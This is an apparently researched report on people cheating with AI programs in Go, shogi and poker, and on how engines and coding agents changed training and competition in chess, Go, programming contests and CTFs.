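### Cheating at Go

Go associations had little reason to worry about programs before 2016, but within a few years anyone with a phone could connect to one that outplayed every professional. The pandemic moved some professional events online. In 2020 the Korea Baduk Association gave a professional a one-year suspension for using an AI program in an online match, Lim reported in the newspaper Asia Economy.

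A similar case followed in China in March 2022, when a Go player used AI in the online preliminaries of the national professional championship. The rules set a one-year ban, plus expulsion for members of the national training team, according to American Go E-Journal's *Chinese Go player gets one-year ban for using AI during national competition* (2022). Global Times reported that the Chinese Weiqi Association suspended the player on the day of the game, gave the win to the opponent and blamed the player's supervisors.

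Returning to the playing hall did not end cheating with AI. In December 2024, referees at the Chinese team championship caught a 19-year-old player with a phone and an AI program during a routine check. The association banned her for eight years, revoked her rank and annulled her results (Sixth Tone, *China Bans Teenage Go Player for Using AI to Cheat*, 2025). The ban was eight times as long as the one in 2022, though smuggling a phone into a hall takes more planning than opening a program at home.

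### Shogi and the Miura case

Shogi, often called Japanese chess, lets players put captured pieces back on the board as their own. This allows many more moves than in chess, and programs took longer to master shogi. From 2012 to 2017, professionals played programs in a series of public matches called the Denō-sen.

| Year | Wins for people | Wins for programs | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
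| 2013 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2014 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2015 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2016 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2017 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

People had only one good year, 2015, partly because of flaws in the programs, which the professionals could practise against beforehand. In one game that year, the professional declined to promote a bishop, which is legal but very unusual. The program's code did not handle the move, so it left its king in check and lost for making an illegal move. In another game, the professional set a trap known to work against that program, and its developer resigned after 21 moves. The series ended in 2017, when the program Ponanza beat Amahiko Satō, who held the Meijin title, one of the two most prestigious in shogi.

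By then the sport had gone through its worst cheating dispute. On 12 October 2016 the Japan Shogi Association suspended Hiroyuki Miura, a player of the highest rank, three days before he was due to challenge for the Ryūō, the other leading title. His opponents had noticed that he often left his seat during games, and suspected him of consulting a program through his phone. On 10 October, seven leading players, including the association's president and Miura's opponent in the title match, had met without him and looked at data showing that his moves regularly matched a program's, according to The Japan Times (2016).

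Miura denied cheating and said the association had not examined the images of his phone and computer that he offered. A raw count of moves that match a program's is weak evidence without a position-by-position check like FIDE's in chess. Miura's accusers also suspected him before they looked for matches, which makes a coincidence more likely to look like proof.

An independent panel reported in late December that it had found no evidence of cheating. The association's president, Koji Tanigawa, apologised, let Miura return to official games in January and announced that he and two other executives would lose about 30% of their pay for three months (The Japan Times (2016)). Tanigawa resigned on 18 January, and Yasumitsu Satō replaced him (The Japan Times (2017)). Miura had already lost his chance to play in the title match.

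The association had announced new rules on 5 October, a week before it suspended Miura. From December, players could not bring phones into the playing area or leave the building during a game. Until then it had relied on players' honour. Rules like these also protect honest players, since a player who had no phone is much harder to accuse.

Amateur events could not always enforce as much. In June 2023 the federation that runs Japan's student championship found that the winner had used a shogi app on his phone during the semi-final and final. Its rules asked players to switch off their phones. Other entrants reported him because he left the board so often.

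### Poker, where a program can play for money

In chess, Go and shogi, both players see the whole position. Poker players hide their cards, and someone who always plays the same cards the same way lets opponents work out what they are, so good play has to be partly random.

Suppose two players reach the last round with 100 chips in the pot, and one bets 100 with either a winning hand or a bluff. The opponent must pay 100 for a chance at 200, so calling breaks even if one bet in three is a bluff. The opponent gains by folding more if the bettor bluffs less often than that, and by always calling if the bettor bluffs more often. A bluff risks 100 to win 100, so the opponent makes bluffing break even by calling half the time. These frequencies are an equilibrium, meaning neither player can do better by changing. In a two-player game, a player who follows the equilibrium cannot be exploited.

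Poker programs approximate an equilibrium for the whole game with a method called counterfactual regret minimisation. The program plays against itself many times. At each decision, it keeps a running total for each option, called regret, of how much better that option would have done than what it actually played. The next time it faces that decision, it chooses options in proportion to their positive regrets. If the totals are −5 for folding, 30 for calling and 10 for raising, it never folds, calls 75% of the time and raises 25%. In two-player games, the average of its strategies over time approaches an equilibrium. Ordinary self-play doesn't guarantee this in practice, so Wang and colleagues suggest the method as one possible remedy for the kind of blind spot they found in KataGo.

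Researchers at the University of Alberta used a version of this method in 2015 to solve two-player limit hold'em, in which bets have fixed sizes. Their strategy was so close to perfect that a lifetime of play would not be enough to reliably detect its losses. No-limit poker has far more possible situations because players can bet any amount.

In January 2017, Libratus, a program built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em poker against four professionals over 20 days at a casino in Pittsburgh. It computed a rough strategy in advance, worked out later rounds in more detail during each hand, and overnight added responses to bet sizes its opponents had favoured. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers dealt each hand twice, with the cards swapped between person and machine. Libratus won by about 1.77 million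 chips, or 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets). Professionals consider 5 big blinds per 100 hands a good result.

Pluribus, built by Brown and Sandholm in 2019, played six-player poker. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose, because the others' combined choices can hurt that player even if they don't collude. Pluribus still used similar methods, and played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time. It won about 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5, so the evidence that it was ahead is good but not overwhelming. Computing its strategy in advance would have cost less than $150 on rented machines.

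Since about 2015, poker players have been able to buy programs called solvers, which compute near-equilibrium play for particular situations. Poker sites let people study with solvers between sessions but ban them during play as "real-time assistance". The ban covers running a solver on a second computer and usually also looking up stored solutions. In September 2020 the site GGPoker said it had closed 13 accounts for using such help, warned 40 other players and confiscated about $1.2 million.

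A poker cheat who plays four tables at once might see 240 hands an hour. With an edge of 5 big blinds per 100 hands and a big blind of $10, that is worth $120 an hour, taken from the other players. Results alone won't expose the cheat quickly, because winnings typically have a standard deviation of about 90 big blinds per 100 hands. After 50,000 hands, or some 200 hours, the average still has a standard error of about 4 big blinds per 100 hands, nearly as large as the edge.

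Comparing a player's moves with a program's is also less direct in poker than in chess, because a poker solver often recommends a mixture of actions. If it calls 60% of the time and folds 40%, neither choice is suspicious in any one hand. A site has to collect many similar hands and check whether a player's frequencies are closer to the solver's than a person could manage. The site does have an advantage over a chess arbiter, because it can see everybody's cards, the time taken over each decision and sometimes the other programs running on the player's computer.

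Cheating with a solver is harder at a live poker table, where dealers and cameras watch the players and a hand lasts only a couple of minutes, but players can still get advice between hands. At the final table of the 2024 World Series of Poker main event, the eventual winner talked between hands to friends in the audience who had poker software open on a laptop. The rules at the time did not clearly forbid this, and the organisers tightened them before the next series.

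### Backgammon, checkers and crosswords

Backgammon uses dice, so a weaker player can beat a perfect one on a given day, and computers reached the level of the best players with little of the drama seen in chess. Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon in the early 1990s. It learned by playing against itself and adjusting each estimate of its winning chances towards the one it made a turn later. If it rated a position at 60% and the next at 52%, it would lower the earlier estimate slightly, say to 59.2%. After 1.5 million training games, it lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point over 40 games.

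TD-Gammon also changed how experts opened. With some opening rolls, they had long placed a lone checker on a valuable point near home, hoping to protect it next turn. TD-Gammon instead advanced one of its two rearmost checkers. Experts tested this move by playing positions out many times, found it was better and largely switched. Later programs could measure the size of almost any mistake, and backgammon players now rate themselves partly by their average error as measured by these programs.

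Checkers went furthest, since the result of perfect play has been proven. In 1990 Chinook, from Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta, finished second to the world champion, Marion Tinsley, at the US championship, which earned it the right to challenge him. Tinsley, who had lost only a handful of serious games in four decades, won their 1992 match by four wins to two with 33 draws. Illness forced him to withdraw from the 1994 rematch after six games, all drawn, and he died the next year, so nobody can say which of them was stronger.

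Schaeffer's team proved in 2007 that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, too many to check one by one. The team worked backwards to record the result of every position with ten pieces or fewer, about 39 trillion, and searched forwards from the start until play reached one of those positions.

The forward search could skip most lines of play, because a proof that Black can at least draw must cover every move by White but only one good reply to each. If each side has three choices on each of ten turns, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible sequences, but a proof for one side needs only 3¹⁰, or 59,049. A second proof of the same size shows that White can also at least draw.

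People still play checkers tournaments. Too many games ended in draws long before computers, so since the 1930s top events have chosen the first three moves by lot. The 2007 proof needed to settle only some of these openings, and no person could memorise it.

Of these contests, a crossword tournament is the most like a programming contest, because everyone gets the same new puzzles and is ranked on accuracy and speed. Matt Ginsberg's program Dr. Fill began competing unofficially in the American Crossword Puzzle Tournament in 2012, when it finished 141st. For the 2021 event, held online, Ginsberg worked with researchers at Berkeley. A neural network proposed likely answers to each clue, and a search picked the combination whose crossing letters agreed best. Dr. Fill made a few mistakes but worked so fast that it narrowly outscored every person. The title and prize went to a human, and Ginsberg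 retired the program.

### Supervision, money and solved games

The table compares these games and programming contests by how easily organisers can watch the players, how much money people play for online and whether anyone has solved the game.

| | Supervision | Money at stake online | Solved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Strong at top events, partial online | Some prize events | No |
| Go | Strong in person, weak online | Some professional qualifiers | No |
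| Shogi | Strong for professionals since 2016, weaker for amateurs | Little | No |
| Poker | Strong live, weak online | In every cash game | Only two-player limit hold'em, almost exactly |
| Backgammon | Good in person, weak online | Some | No |
| Checkers | Good in person, weak online | Little | Yes, a draw |
| Crosswords | Good in person, weak online | Little | Each puzzle has a set answer |
| Algorithm contests | Strong at finals, weak in online rounds | Little, but ratings can help in getting a job | Setters have solutions before the contest |

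Whether a game is solved seems to matter least to how much cheating it attracts. A cheat only needs better moves than the opponent's, and chess has had far more trouble with cheating than checkers, even though checkers is solved and chess is not. Money matters more, since it pays for patience and good equipment. But nearly all the accounts that Chess.com closes for cheating belong to people who were playing only for a rating.

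Supervision makes the clearest difference. Organisers who control the room can search for a phone, as the Chinese referees did, and protect an innocent player from the kind of suspicion Miura faced. Online, they mostly have to infer cheating from the moves. People still play online, but this has made online results less trustworthy in all of these games.

Online programming rounds are weakly supervised and rank thousands of entrants together. The Codeforces user di_z pointed out that a cheat at Go harms one opponent at a time, while a cheat in a Codeforces round pushes down everyone who finishes below. di_z also wrote that online Go competition had "effectively collapsed" after AI overtook people, but gave no figures. The same worry about online programming contests is easier to defend, because there are few in-person contests for people who have left school or university, so a player who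 distrusts the online rankings has almost nowhere else to compete.

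## Did people get better by training with machines?

Chess and Go players are not allowed to consult an engine during serious games, but they can train with one. Researchers can measure whether this helps by using a modern engine to grade every move in the records of past games. Most of the evidence, from chess since the 1970s and Go since 2017, shows that players improved. Programming contestants have had strong AI models for a much shorter time, and it is less clear what they learn from these models.

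### What a machine adds to practice

A player who loses a long game often doesn't know which move caused the loss. A stronger player could point out the mistake, but strong players are scarce and they disagree, whereas an engine grades every move. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, quote Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked Go player. Shin says players used to replay a finished game together and discuss where it went wrong, but those discussions have become almost meaningless. He now calls a move an error if it cuts the winning chance from 60% to 40%, and a critical mistake if it cuts the chance from 80% to 20%.

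A machine is also always available as an opponent, which matters most to someone with no strong club nearby. The player can try a move, see the reply, take the move back and try another.

Engines also suggest moves that people had overlooked or rejected, such as the early corner invasion that Go professionals now play routinely. A player can memorise the sequence that follows, or work out why it is good and use the idea in other positions. Memorising stops helping once the opponent plays something unexpected.

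### Chess computers on one side of the Iron Curtain

The first commercial chess computer went on sale in the West in 1977. A Western embargo on electronics kept such machines out of the Soviet Union until about 1989. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) uses this gap as a natural experiment, with data on about 20,000 tournament players in Western Europe and the Soviet Union and more than 500,000 of their games from 1970 to 2000.

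The method compares how much each group changed. If Western players gained 30 rating points over some period while Soviet players of the same age gained 19, the estimated effect of computers would be the difference, 11 points. Subtracting the Soviet gain removes the effect of better books and anything else that helped both groups.

Gaessler and Piezunka found a gain of 11 Elo points, which raises a player's expected score against a formerly equal opponent from 0.500 to 0.516. The gain is small, but it is an average over all players in a region where computers were on sale, because nobody recorded which players used one. If a quarter of them did and the rest gained nothing, the users gained about 44 points on average.

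The two regions showed no systematic difference before 1977. Western players then pulled ahead, and the gap closed after 1989. The closing of the gap is weaker evidence, since Soviet players could also travel more freely by then. Two more detailed findings make it likelier that computers caused the gain:

- Early computers always opened the same way when they had the white pieces, so people usually took White themselves. Western players' moves improved more in their games as White than as Black, though the difference could be due to chance.
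- The gain was confined to players weaker than the best computer on sale that year. When Gaessler and Piezunka pretended in their calculations that the computers had been 250 or 500 points stronger, the effect shrank and often disappeared.

Players with fewer chances to meet human opponents benefited more from computers. The gain was about 25% smaller where chess events were one standard deviation more common. Players with access to computers also entered fewer tournaments, perhaps because they no longer needed tournaments for practice.

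But computers were poor at teaching players to take advantage of an opponent's mistakes. Gaessler and Piezunka counted the worst tenth of moves as blunders. An opponent's blunders helped everyone win, but they helped players with access to computers less. This is probably because machines don't lose concentration, so people who trained with them had less practice at spotting careless mistakes. Gaessler and Piezunka suggest that a machine that blundered now and then might be a better training partner.

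The best players could not learn much from these computers until the 1990s, when programs caught up with them. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, graded 11.6 million moves by elite players and found that quality improved steadily over four decades, without a sudden jump. Only the youngest top players made marked gains in the late 1990s, when powerful home computers, strong engines and online game collections became available at about the same time. The record for youngest grandmaster also fell quickly in that decade. Bobby Fischer's 1958 record of 15 years and 6 months stood until 1991, and by 2002 the record was 12 years and 7 months. These data can't separate the effect of engines from that of the internet.

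Bilalić and colleagues also found no clear effect from the neural-network engines that appeared in the late 2010s. Elite players had already trained for over a decade with engines much stronger than themselves, so they may have had less left to learn from the new ones.

### Go before and after 2017

Go players had nothing comparable to learn from until February 2017, when an update made the free program Leela stronger than any professional. Choi and colleagues compared play before and after this release. They used the first 30 moves of 24,973 games from 2015 to 2019, or 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals. For each player in each game, they calculated

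move quality = average over the player's 15 moves of (winning chance after the player's move − winning chance after the program's best move)

Before the release, a typical player lost about 2.47 percentage points of winning chance per move, or about 37 points over the opening, and the opponent lost about as much. After the release, the average loss per move fell by 0.756 points, or 30.5%. The improvement was about 0.22 points in the first full quarter and grew by roughly 0.12 points each quarter after that. Before 2017, the trend had been almost flat.

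Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used the program KataGo to grade 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. KataGo simulated 10,000 continuations for each move. Move quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

A weakness of both studies is that they grade players with the same family of programs that players train with, so someone who copies a program's habits will score well even where the program is wrong. Attacks on KataGo showed that it has blind spots, but these concern rare positions. Game results are an independent check. Players under 27 improved most, and their winning rate against older players rose from 53.1% before the release to 58.5% after it. Part of that rise may come from the younger players gaining experience.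 After allowing for rank and other differences, Choi and colleagues estimated the gain at 2.4 percentage points.

Every professional could also download the programs, so there was no comparison group that went entirely without them. Choi and colleagues had no record of who used a program, so they looked for groups that probably used one less. Professionals in Japan, where interest in AlphaGo was much lower, improved less than those in China and South Korea. The release of Crazy Stone, an earlier program far below professional strength, brought no improvement, which matches the finding that only stronger chess computers helped.

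Bilalić and colleagues describe the cleanest comparison, a study of Go players in the South Korean army who had no access to the new programs. These players did not improve significantly, while players outside the army did.

Both weaker and stronger professionals improved, by up to 49.3% for the lowest-rated players in Choi and colleagues' sample and up to 44.8% for the top tenth. Younger players gained 0.20 to 0.27 points per move more than older ones. They may have learned faster or just used the programs more, but the data don't show which.

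### Memory or understanding?

Players could have achieved some of this by memorising the programs' openings. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that since 2017 people's moves have far more often matched those of a program like AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo. It suggests that people may be copying the programs' solutions and passing them on.

Shin and colleagues tested whether memorisation explained the improvement. By move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence that appears in no earlier record, so players can't have memorised the best move for the whole board. Yet move quality also rose for moves 21 to 50. It rose among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and in replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's line.

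These tests rule out copying of whole openings, but not memorisation of smaller parts. Much of a Go opening consists of separate sequences in the four corners, so a player can combine memorised corners into a position nobody has seen. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may still be its second choice or another program's first choice.

Players probably improved outside the opening too, but by much less. Choi and colleagues found that younger players gained 0.203 points per move more than older ones over the first 30 moves of a game, but only 0.050 more over the first 180. Each player makes 15 of the first 30 moves and 90 of the first 180, so the total extra gains are about 3.0 and 4.5 points. That leaves about 1.5 points for a player's 75 moves after the opening, or 0.02 per move, a tenth of the opening figure. Choi and colleagues think the opening offers more to learn because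 it has the most possible moves and is the hardest stage to judge. Memory also helps most in the opening.

There is better evidence that players learned to experiment. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not in the historical record, and found that these moves came earlier after 2016. Before the new programs, a game's first new move was on average 0.61 percentage points worse than familiar moves. Afterwards it was only 0.09 points worse. To test whether players were just repeating new ideas from programs, Shin and colleagues added 600,000 program moves to the record, dated just before the change, and the result was almost the same. They say it is still an open question whether novelty caused the improvement or merely came with it.

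### Teaching champions without words

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach ideas directly. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing itself, without studying human games. Its neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers, z. When AlphaZero preferred one plan to another, Schut and colleagues looked for a list of weights v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that at every step

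v · z(preferred plan) ≥ v · z(rejected plan)

The weights then measure something that the preferred plan has more of. Schut and colleagues call this a concept, and nobody has to name it in advance. They kept a concept only if a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and apply it to new positions, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They also discarded concepts that human games explained as well as AlphaZero's own games did.

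Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on these concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions, without an explanation or a name for the idea, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop directly on e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop from g5, provoking Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then moved it to e3. The pawn move weakened the shelter of Black's king just enough for White to sacrifice its queen a few moves later and come out ahead.

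| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's solutions | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters found the move AlphaZero chose in 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. The study had no comparison group that took both tests without the lesson, and some puzzles may have been harder than others. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may simply have encouraged the grandmasters to look for strange moves. They present the result as a proof of concept, and it doesn't show whether the grandmasters played better in tournaments.

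### How programming contestants train with AI

Programming contestants already had some of what engines brought to chess. Online judges mark a program within seconds, and sites keep old problems and publish contestants' solutions after each contest. But many contestants had no one to explain a solution to them, especially once they were too advanced for ordinary courses.

Contestants now ask language models for help. Pan and colleagues interviewed 37 people in competitive programming in the summer of 2025 and surveyed 207 contestants. Contestants used models most after a contest, when they went back to problems they had failed to solve. They asked for hints, simpler explanations and the cause of a crash. Between contests, they also had models write routine code, such as standard data structures, and look up syntax.

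In the survey, contestants gave an average of 3.15 on a five-point scale to the statement that models help them learn new techniques, but 2.15 to the statement that models improve their performance. Their worry about becoming too dependent on models averaged 3.71. "If I let it do all the thinking, I won't improve my own skills," said one contestant with a Codeforces rating of 2118. Others complained of code that failed on special cases and explanations that sounded confident but were wrong.

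Higher-rated contestants used models less, but the correlation was weak (−0.227), so rating explains only about 5% of the differences in use. The correlation doesn't show that models hold people back. In 2025, models still failed on the hardest problems, so a contestant rated 3333 had little to learn from them. That contestant told Pan and colleagues that using models to fill gaps in reasoning was mostly a waste of time. Chess players who were stronger than the early computers also had little to learn from them.

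That has probably changed now that models outscore the best contestants. In *From code to reasoning* (Raxmatullayeva, 2026), Xu Qiwen, a gold medallist at the 2026 IOI, said he now studies how AI systems approach problems, which inspires his own problem solving. Myriam Faltin, a Swiss contestant at the same event, said that knowing which algorithm to use takes intuition, which comes from spending time on hard problems before looking for a solution.

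Models are less useful for creating practice problems. The problem setters whom Pan and colleagues interviewed used them to write test generators and translate programs, but invented the problems themselves. Beckett Bradford, a New York high-school student, reports a similar limit in mathematics in Proofs and Prompts' *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?* (2026). He invented a problem and solved it in forty minutes, and GPT-6 found a cleaner solution in about three, but he finds models poor at writing good olympiad problems. He has seen many students use models in place of a search engine when they are stuck, and his impression is that this has little effect on their results in supervised contests.

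The effect of training with machines is harder to measure in programming contests than in Go. An engine can grade a Go move from 1950, but no one can put contest results from 2015 and 2026 on the same scale, because the problems differ. Codeforces ratings are relative, so they would stay the same if everyone improved equally.

### Why a solution teaches less than a score

Experiments outside contests show that practising with AI can backfire. In a 2025 study of nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, Bastani and colleagues let some practise mathematics with GPT-4. These students scored 48% higher in practice than students without it, but 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI. Other students used a version that gave hints prepared by teachers and withheld the answers. They did about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI.

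*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a similar effect among 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar Python library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67% for those without one, and did not finish the coding tasks significantly faster. Assistant users who asked for explanations tended to learn more than those who had it write the code. Neither experiment involved contestants, who choose to practise and want to improve.

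The type of feedback may explain why Go players gained from their programs while these students and programmers lost out. An engine's score shows a player how bad a move was, but the player still has to work out why. Even a player who sees the best move learns the answer to only one of the hundred or so decisions in the game.

A contest problem often depends on one idea. In the string-flipping problem, the idea is to rewrite the count of differing digits as two sliding sums, and a contestant who reads this has little left to practise except coding it. An engine's score is more like the judge's "wrong answer", which leaves the contestant to find the idea.

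Hints fall between a verdict and a full solution. A contestant stuck on the same problem might ask only whether the slow program is worth speeding up, or which part of the count to rewrite. A model can also explain in words why an idea works, which the Go programs can't do. But the judge can test only the model's program, not its explanation, and the beginners who most need the explanation are the least able to notice when it is wrong.

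## Do people still add anything when machines are allowed?

Most chess and Go events treat machine help during play as cheating, but a few contests allow it, and their results give some idea of what a person adds. Chess players tried this first. For some years a person working with an engine, a pairing often called a centaur, could beat the best engines playing alone, but that advantage later faded. Programming contests have only recently had to deal with AI agents, which write, run and correct code on their own. People still make a difference in these contests, but much of their work now happens before the contest starts.

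### Centaur chess

Kasparov proposed the idea soon after he lost to Deep Blue. In June 1998, in León, Spain, he played six games against Veselin Topalov in a format he called Advanced Chess, which gave each player a computer with an engine and a database of past games. The match ended 3–3. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess, and he later wrote that the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Ten games are too few to measure the effect, but it makes sense that an engine gives more help to the player who is weaker at calculating.

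In 2005 the chess site Playchess held an online tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Several grandmasters entered with engines, and the chess supercomputer Hydra also competed. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the tournament using several engines on ordinary computers. The stronger of the two was rated about 1700. By the Elo formula, a player with that rating would score about one point in every 180 games against a grandmaster rated 2600.

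Cramton and Stephen managed the engines well, comparing their suggestions and making them search deeper where the choice mattered. Kasparov concluded that weak players with a good method for using computers could beat a strong computer alone, as well as strong players who used their computers less well.

A person helps such a team only by overruling an engine, or choosing between engines, and being right often enough. If a correct override raises the team's expected score by 0.02 points and a wrong one lowers it by 0.10, overruling helps only if the person is right more than five times in six (0.10 / 0.12). As engines improve, correct overrides become rarer and gain less, while a human mistake loses as many points as before.

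Later online events fit this reasoning. At a 2014 event, human-machine teams won 53 games and unaided engines won 42. At a comparable 2017 event, an unaided engine finished first. The win counts are weak evidence because they don't account for how many games each group played or what hardware it used. Organisers have held few such events since, so nobody can say exactly when people stopped adding strength.

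Players called these events freestyle chess. The name now usually means Chess960, because a professional tour that Magnus Carlsen helped start adopted it.

### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess players have days for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines because it can't check what they do at home. In its strongest events, the share of games drawn rose from roughly half in the 1990s to around four in five by the early 2010s. In recent world championship finals it has been well over nine in ten.

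In a typical final, 17 players each play all the others, making 136 games. If 95% are draws, only about seven games have a winner, so at least ten players finish without a win, and a single win can decide the title.

This doesn't prove that people contribute nothing. Chess is almost certainly a draw with perfect play, and an engine with days to think rarely makes a mistake big enough to lose, so a player who finds slightly better moves than the engine's will usually still draw. The person's remaining work is mostly choosing openings that keep the position complicated and deciding which lines the engines should spend days on.

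Some ICCF rules allow more decisive results. In ordinary chess a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, but the ICCF lets players claim a win from tables of perfect endgame play even if the win would take longer. It also runs Chess960 events, but neither measure has brought decisive games back to the top finals.

### ISUCON 2026

Programming problems leave much more room for improvement. ISUCON is a Japanese contest in which teams of one to three people have eight hours to speed up a slow web service (ISUCON, 2026). The previous contest was in December 2024, before coding agents became common. The next is on 31 October 2026, and the organisers have put no limits on AI.

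whywaita (2026), in *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評*, explains that decision on behalf of the team that set the problem. They couldn't have enforced a ban, and they felt that the fastest team should win by whatever means it liked. They did worry that the contest would come down to how much each team spent on agents. People practising on old ISUCON problems had reported that agents passed the original winning scores in a very short time.

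The setters tried to write a problem in which human direction would matter. They wanted one that contestants could not win just by speeding up the code, that an agent could not solve from a downloaded copy, and that did not require guessing at arbitrary tricks.

The result was a photo-sharing service with users in Asia, Europe and America. Every message between regions took an extra 100 milliseconds, and all regions shared one database in Asia. A European server that queried it ten times for one request spent a second waiting. In the simulated load, users who could post their photo within 0.25 seconds each invited two new users for the next day. Those who needed one second invited 1.5 on average, and those who needed two seconds or more invited nobody. To score well, a team had to keep data in every region and still show each change everywhere at once. Other difficulties appeared only in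 the server's logs or in stored data too large to fit in memory, so an agent that read only the source code would miss them.

The setters also left out the "N+1 query", a fault in almost every earlier ISUCON. A program with this fault asks the database for a list and then sends another query for each item on it. Agents fix the fault immediately, so it no longer tests anyone.

Of the 856 teams that registered, 662 completed at least one run of the scoring benchmark. The winner was kawasy, a former chief technology officer of Wantedly. laiso (2026), in *ISUCON2026をClaude Codeが優勝したらしい*, reports that kawasy let Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, run uninterrupted for the whole eight hours. But kawasy had spent more than three months on the "harness", the prompts, checks and tools around the model. This work included practice on old and self-made problems, an agent that audited the work, and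 a tool that used past scores and the remaining time to determine when to stop. In laiso's view, the preparation mattered more than the unattended run. The setters had wanted a problem that needed human judgement, and kawasy seems to have supplied most of that judgement before the contest.

The runner-up started differently, according to *ISUCON2026 準優勝 参加記* (ichyo, 2026), a post tagged as AI-generated. First, one agent read the original program and described what the service did. Then another agent, given only that description and the contest manual, designed a new version that kept its data in memory. Hiding the original code kept the second agent from copying a design that the setters had made slow on purpose.

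After that, ichyo mostly watched and sometimes asked a question. He asked why one of the two Asian servers was idle, and whether the servers outside Asia were faster at signing image links, a step that proves a link is genuine. They were, taking 0.09 milliseconds per signature against 0.59 in Asia. These questions led the team to start using the idle server and speed up the signing. The score then rose from 92,537 at 12:27 to 204,650 at 13:02, and the final score was 475,546.

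Other teams relied on agents just as heavily and scored much less. *ISUCON2026に参加して学生2位でした* (pirosiki, 2026) describes a two-person team that planned not to read or write code. They read the manual and tried the service in a browser while the AI worked, and came 36th with 211,213 points.

In *ISUCON 2026 リアクティブ二子玉川～♪ ブログ #ISUCON*, ikura-hamu (2026) reports that a team of three scored about 127,000. Each member ran separate agents, and the team planned to pick the best version at the end. The agents got in each other's way when they installed new versions on the servers, so the team had them take turns by posting messages on Discord. The members also competed for time on the benchmark. One member concluded that coordinating the people had become the bottleneck and considered entering alone next time. Almost half of the registered teams (410) already had only one member.

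That team's experience also suggests that spending does not decide the result. One member bought a $500 subscription at the start and had 10% of the allowance left by noon. Another used only 19% of the weekly allowance on a $200 plan and did not know how to use more of it well. A third noted that the winner had used surprisingly few tokens. This evidence covers only a handful of teams, and laiso suspects kawasy's months of preparation were expensive, so money may have mattered before the contest.

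Agents made extra work for the organisers too. Contestants sent 118 questions about the rules during the day. Some had evidently been written by agents and sent unedited, as they contained numbered lists and quotations from the manual. One team sent three in about eight minutes. The organisers used a bot to draft answers, but people made the decisions. They expect to need a tool to sort the questions in future.

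### A new language for the ICFP contest

The ICFP Programming Contest is a three-day event linked to an academic conference on functional programming. Entrants can use any language and any tools. Royalty (2026) explains in *I'm running a programming contest* that the organisers would have found it unsatisfying if an unmonitored agent running in a loop for 72 hours could win. So for the July 2026 contest, Royalty and three friends invented a programming language called littleman.

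A littleman program is a two-dimensional grid of characters. Esolang's *Littleman* (2026) describes "little men" who move up, down, left or right across the grid and carry out the instruction in the square they stand on. They exchange data through pipes that the programmer draws on the grid. Contestants therefore have to plan each program's spatial layout, and language models could not have seen any littleman code in training.

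AI did well despite the contest's language, but using it did not guarantee a win. According to comments on Hacker News (2026), about 40 of roughly 268 teams solved every problem. The 23rd-place team used only AI, and its entrant confirmed relying on Anthropic's Claude Fable while spending most of one contest day at a swimming pool. The 24th-place team apparently wrote most of its code by hand. An entrant who used no AI finished around the middle.

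So an agent with little supervision did about as well as a very good team working mostly by hand. Twenty-two teams did better, but they may have used agents too, so the result doesn't show that a team needed people to win.

The roles of people and machines were easier to tell apart in 2025, when team Unagi shared first prize with team MOYOU, according to the prize list of the ICFP Programming Contest (2025). Unagi's members wrote their solution themselves, then gave it to ShinkaEvolve, a system from Sakana AI that uses language models to repeatedly rewrite and improve a program. ShinkaEvolve found a better way to express the problem as logical formulas, which a standard solver could then solve faster.

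### Capture the flag

In a capture-the-flag contest (CTF), teams break into deliberately vulnerable programs or crack codes to find hidden strings called flags, each worth points. Many of these contests are online and open to anyone, and AI agents have changed them faster than any other kind of event in this report.

*The CTF scene is dead* (May 2026) is an essay by someone who played in an international team that regularly placed in the top ten until the end of 2025. When GPT-4 appeared, a player could paste in a medium-difficulty cryptography challenge and have the answer ten minutes later, but the model could not solve most hard challenges. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, could solve almost every medium challenge and some hard ones. Teams began to start one agent per challenge automatically, let the agents run for an hour, and then work only on the unsolved challenges.

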